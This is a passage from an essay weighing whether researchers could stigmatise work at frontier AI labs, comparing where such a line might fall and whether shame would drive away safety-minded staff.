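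Many of the people whose disapproval would hurt these researchers most don't think the work is wrong. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction close to zero, as LeCun does, has no reason to shun a colleague over that risk. But sceptics can still condemn people, as Newport does, for building something those people believe could kill everyone. If more sceptics agreed with him, researchers could form a norm against the work without first agreeing on how likely extinction is.

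### Where would the line go?

The profession would also have to agree on which work is shameful. It could draw the line in at least three places:

| What counts as shameful | Who would be on the wrong side | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any job at a frontier lab | Everyone there, including safety staff | It condemns people who joined to reduce the danger |
| Capabilities work | People who make models more powerful | Much safety research does this too |
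| Training aimed at superintelligence | People working on the most advanced models | Labs get there in small steps |

Miller wants the first line, arguing that safety teams mainly improve a company's image. That line is easy to apply because anyone can find out where a person works. But it would treat Hubinger the same as someone who joined for the money and never thinks about the risk.

The second line fits most people's sense of who is responsible, but safety staff make it less clear. At a party for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, someone jokingly accused a friend at a large AI safety organisation of selling out. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee (2023) asked people to stop criticising those who do safety work at the labs. Many readers thought this also defended capabilities researchers, so Eevee had to cross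 out some of the wording and explain.

Even specialists in AI careers struggle to tell safety jobs from capabilities jobs. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* describes a complaint about the lab jobs that 80,000 Hours recommends. The organisation removed one of them, a software engineering post on a "human data" team, because it looked potentially more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had suggested. If specialists can misjudge a job, a colleague at a conference can't be expected to know whether to disapprove of it.

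Safety staff also make the rest of the company look better. A capabilities researcher can point out that people who understand the danger work alongside her and haven't asked her to quit. She may be right to find that reassuring, but her safety colleagues also need her cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. People outside the labs may hold back for a similar reason. *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety* suggests that many safety advocates quietly hope to work at a lab one day and so won't denounce a future employer. That is only one person's impression, but lab jobs are among the best paid in the field.

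Coxon has moved towards the third line. He told AFP that Anthropic "should refuse" to do recursive self-improvement, and the November protesters wanted the same limit. Newport would instead draw the line at one kind of product, AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could give those up and lose almost none of their expected revenue.

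A narrow line like this probably has the best chance of support inside the labs. Staff who believe that today's models are fairly safe could help to enforce it without condemning their own careers, much as biologists in 1974 gave up a few experiments and carried on with the rest. But AI systems already help to build their successors, so the profession would have to decide how much help is too much. A narrow line could also make everything short of it look respectable, as the taboo on using nuclear weapons made designing them look respectable.

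### Would stigma drive out the careful?

Shame works best on people with a conscience, which may be the most serious objection to using it against the labs. Alberto expects the worried staff to leave, and those keen to build superhuman AI to speed up once nobody is holding them back. Miller's prediction has the same weakness, because if only researchers sensitive to stigma leave the field, the rest will be left to build superintelligence.

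The reaction to Miller's plea suggests this could happen. The alignment researcher at OpenAI who objected to it said he works on alignment because he takes the risk very seriously. Colleagues who never think about extinction were much less likely to see the thread, let alone feel ashamed.

One reply is that any departure slows a lab down if good researchers are scarce. Suppose 100 researchers would need four years to build superintelligence, and stigma makes 20 of them leave the industry. If progress depends only on the number of researchers, the remaining 80 need five years. Suppose the extra year of preparation lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points. If stigma also drives out the safety researchers, and losing them adds three points, the risk rises by one point overall. If the safety researchers instead move to an organisation such as METR, and their departure adds only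 one point, the risk still falls by one. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters which jobs the profession stigmatises.

When Turner was planning his campaign, he judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, because a few stars are responsible for so much of the progress. The stars are also hard to shame, since they have admirers and job offers everywhere. He also worried that if a group of senior people threatened to leave, a company could break up the group by offering some of them $15 million each to stay.

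Losing researchers may also slow AI development less as time goes on. Axios reports that some researchers fear losing their bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models. If that happens, a wave of refusals in 2030 would delay superintelligence much less than the same wave in 2026.

The other reply is that a norm also affects the people who stay. Google's experience with military work gives this some support. According to a *New York Times* report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026, partly because it had dropped a military contract after employee protests in 2018. But the norm was too weak to stop Google from signing the new deal the next month.

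OpenAI's record supports the objection more strongly. When safety researchers left in 2024, those who stayed had fewer allies, and the company broke up their teams. But the researchers who left did so mostly because they lost trust in OpenAI, not because colleagues elsewhere were shaming them. Stigma strong enough to drive out safety staff might also make the company's remaining engineers more cautious, but nobody has tested this.

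Hiring records could help settle the question. Suppose that before September 2026, 20% of people offered jobs at a lab turned them down, in both safety and capabilities. If 40% of safety candidates now refuse but only 21% of capabilities candidates do, stigma is probably driving away mainly the careful people. If the figures were reversed, it would be slowing the dangerous work without driving away many of the people who try to make it safer. Where the candidates went instead would also matter, because someone who turns down Anthropic for OpenAI hasn't slowed anything. Researchers would also need to check whether the people who stayed had become more willing to delay a model or refuse a task, since a norm could change what they do without making anyone leave.
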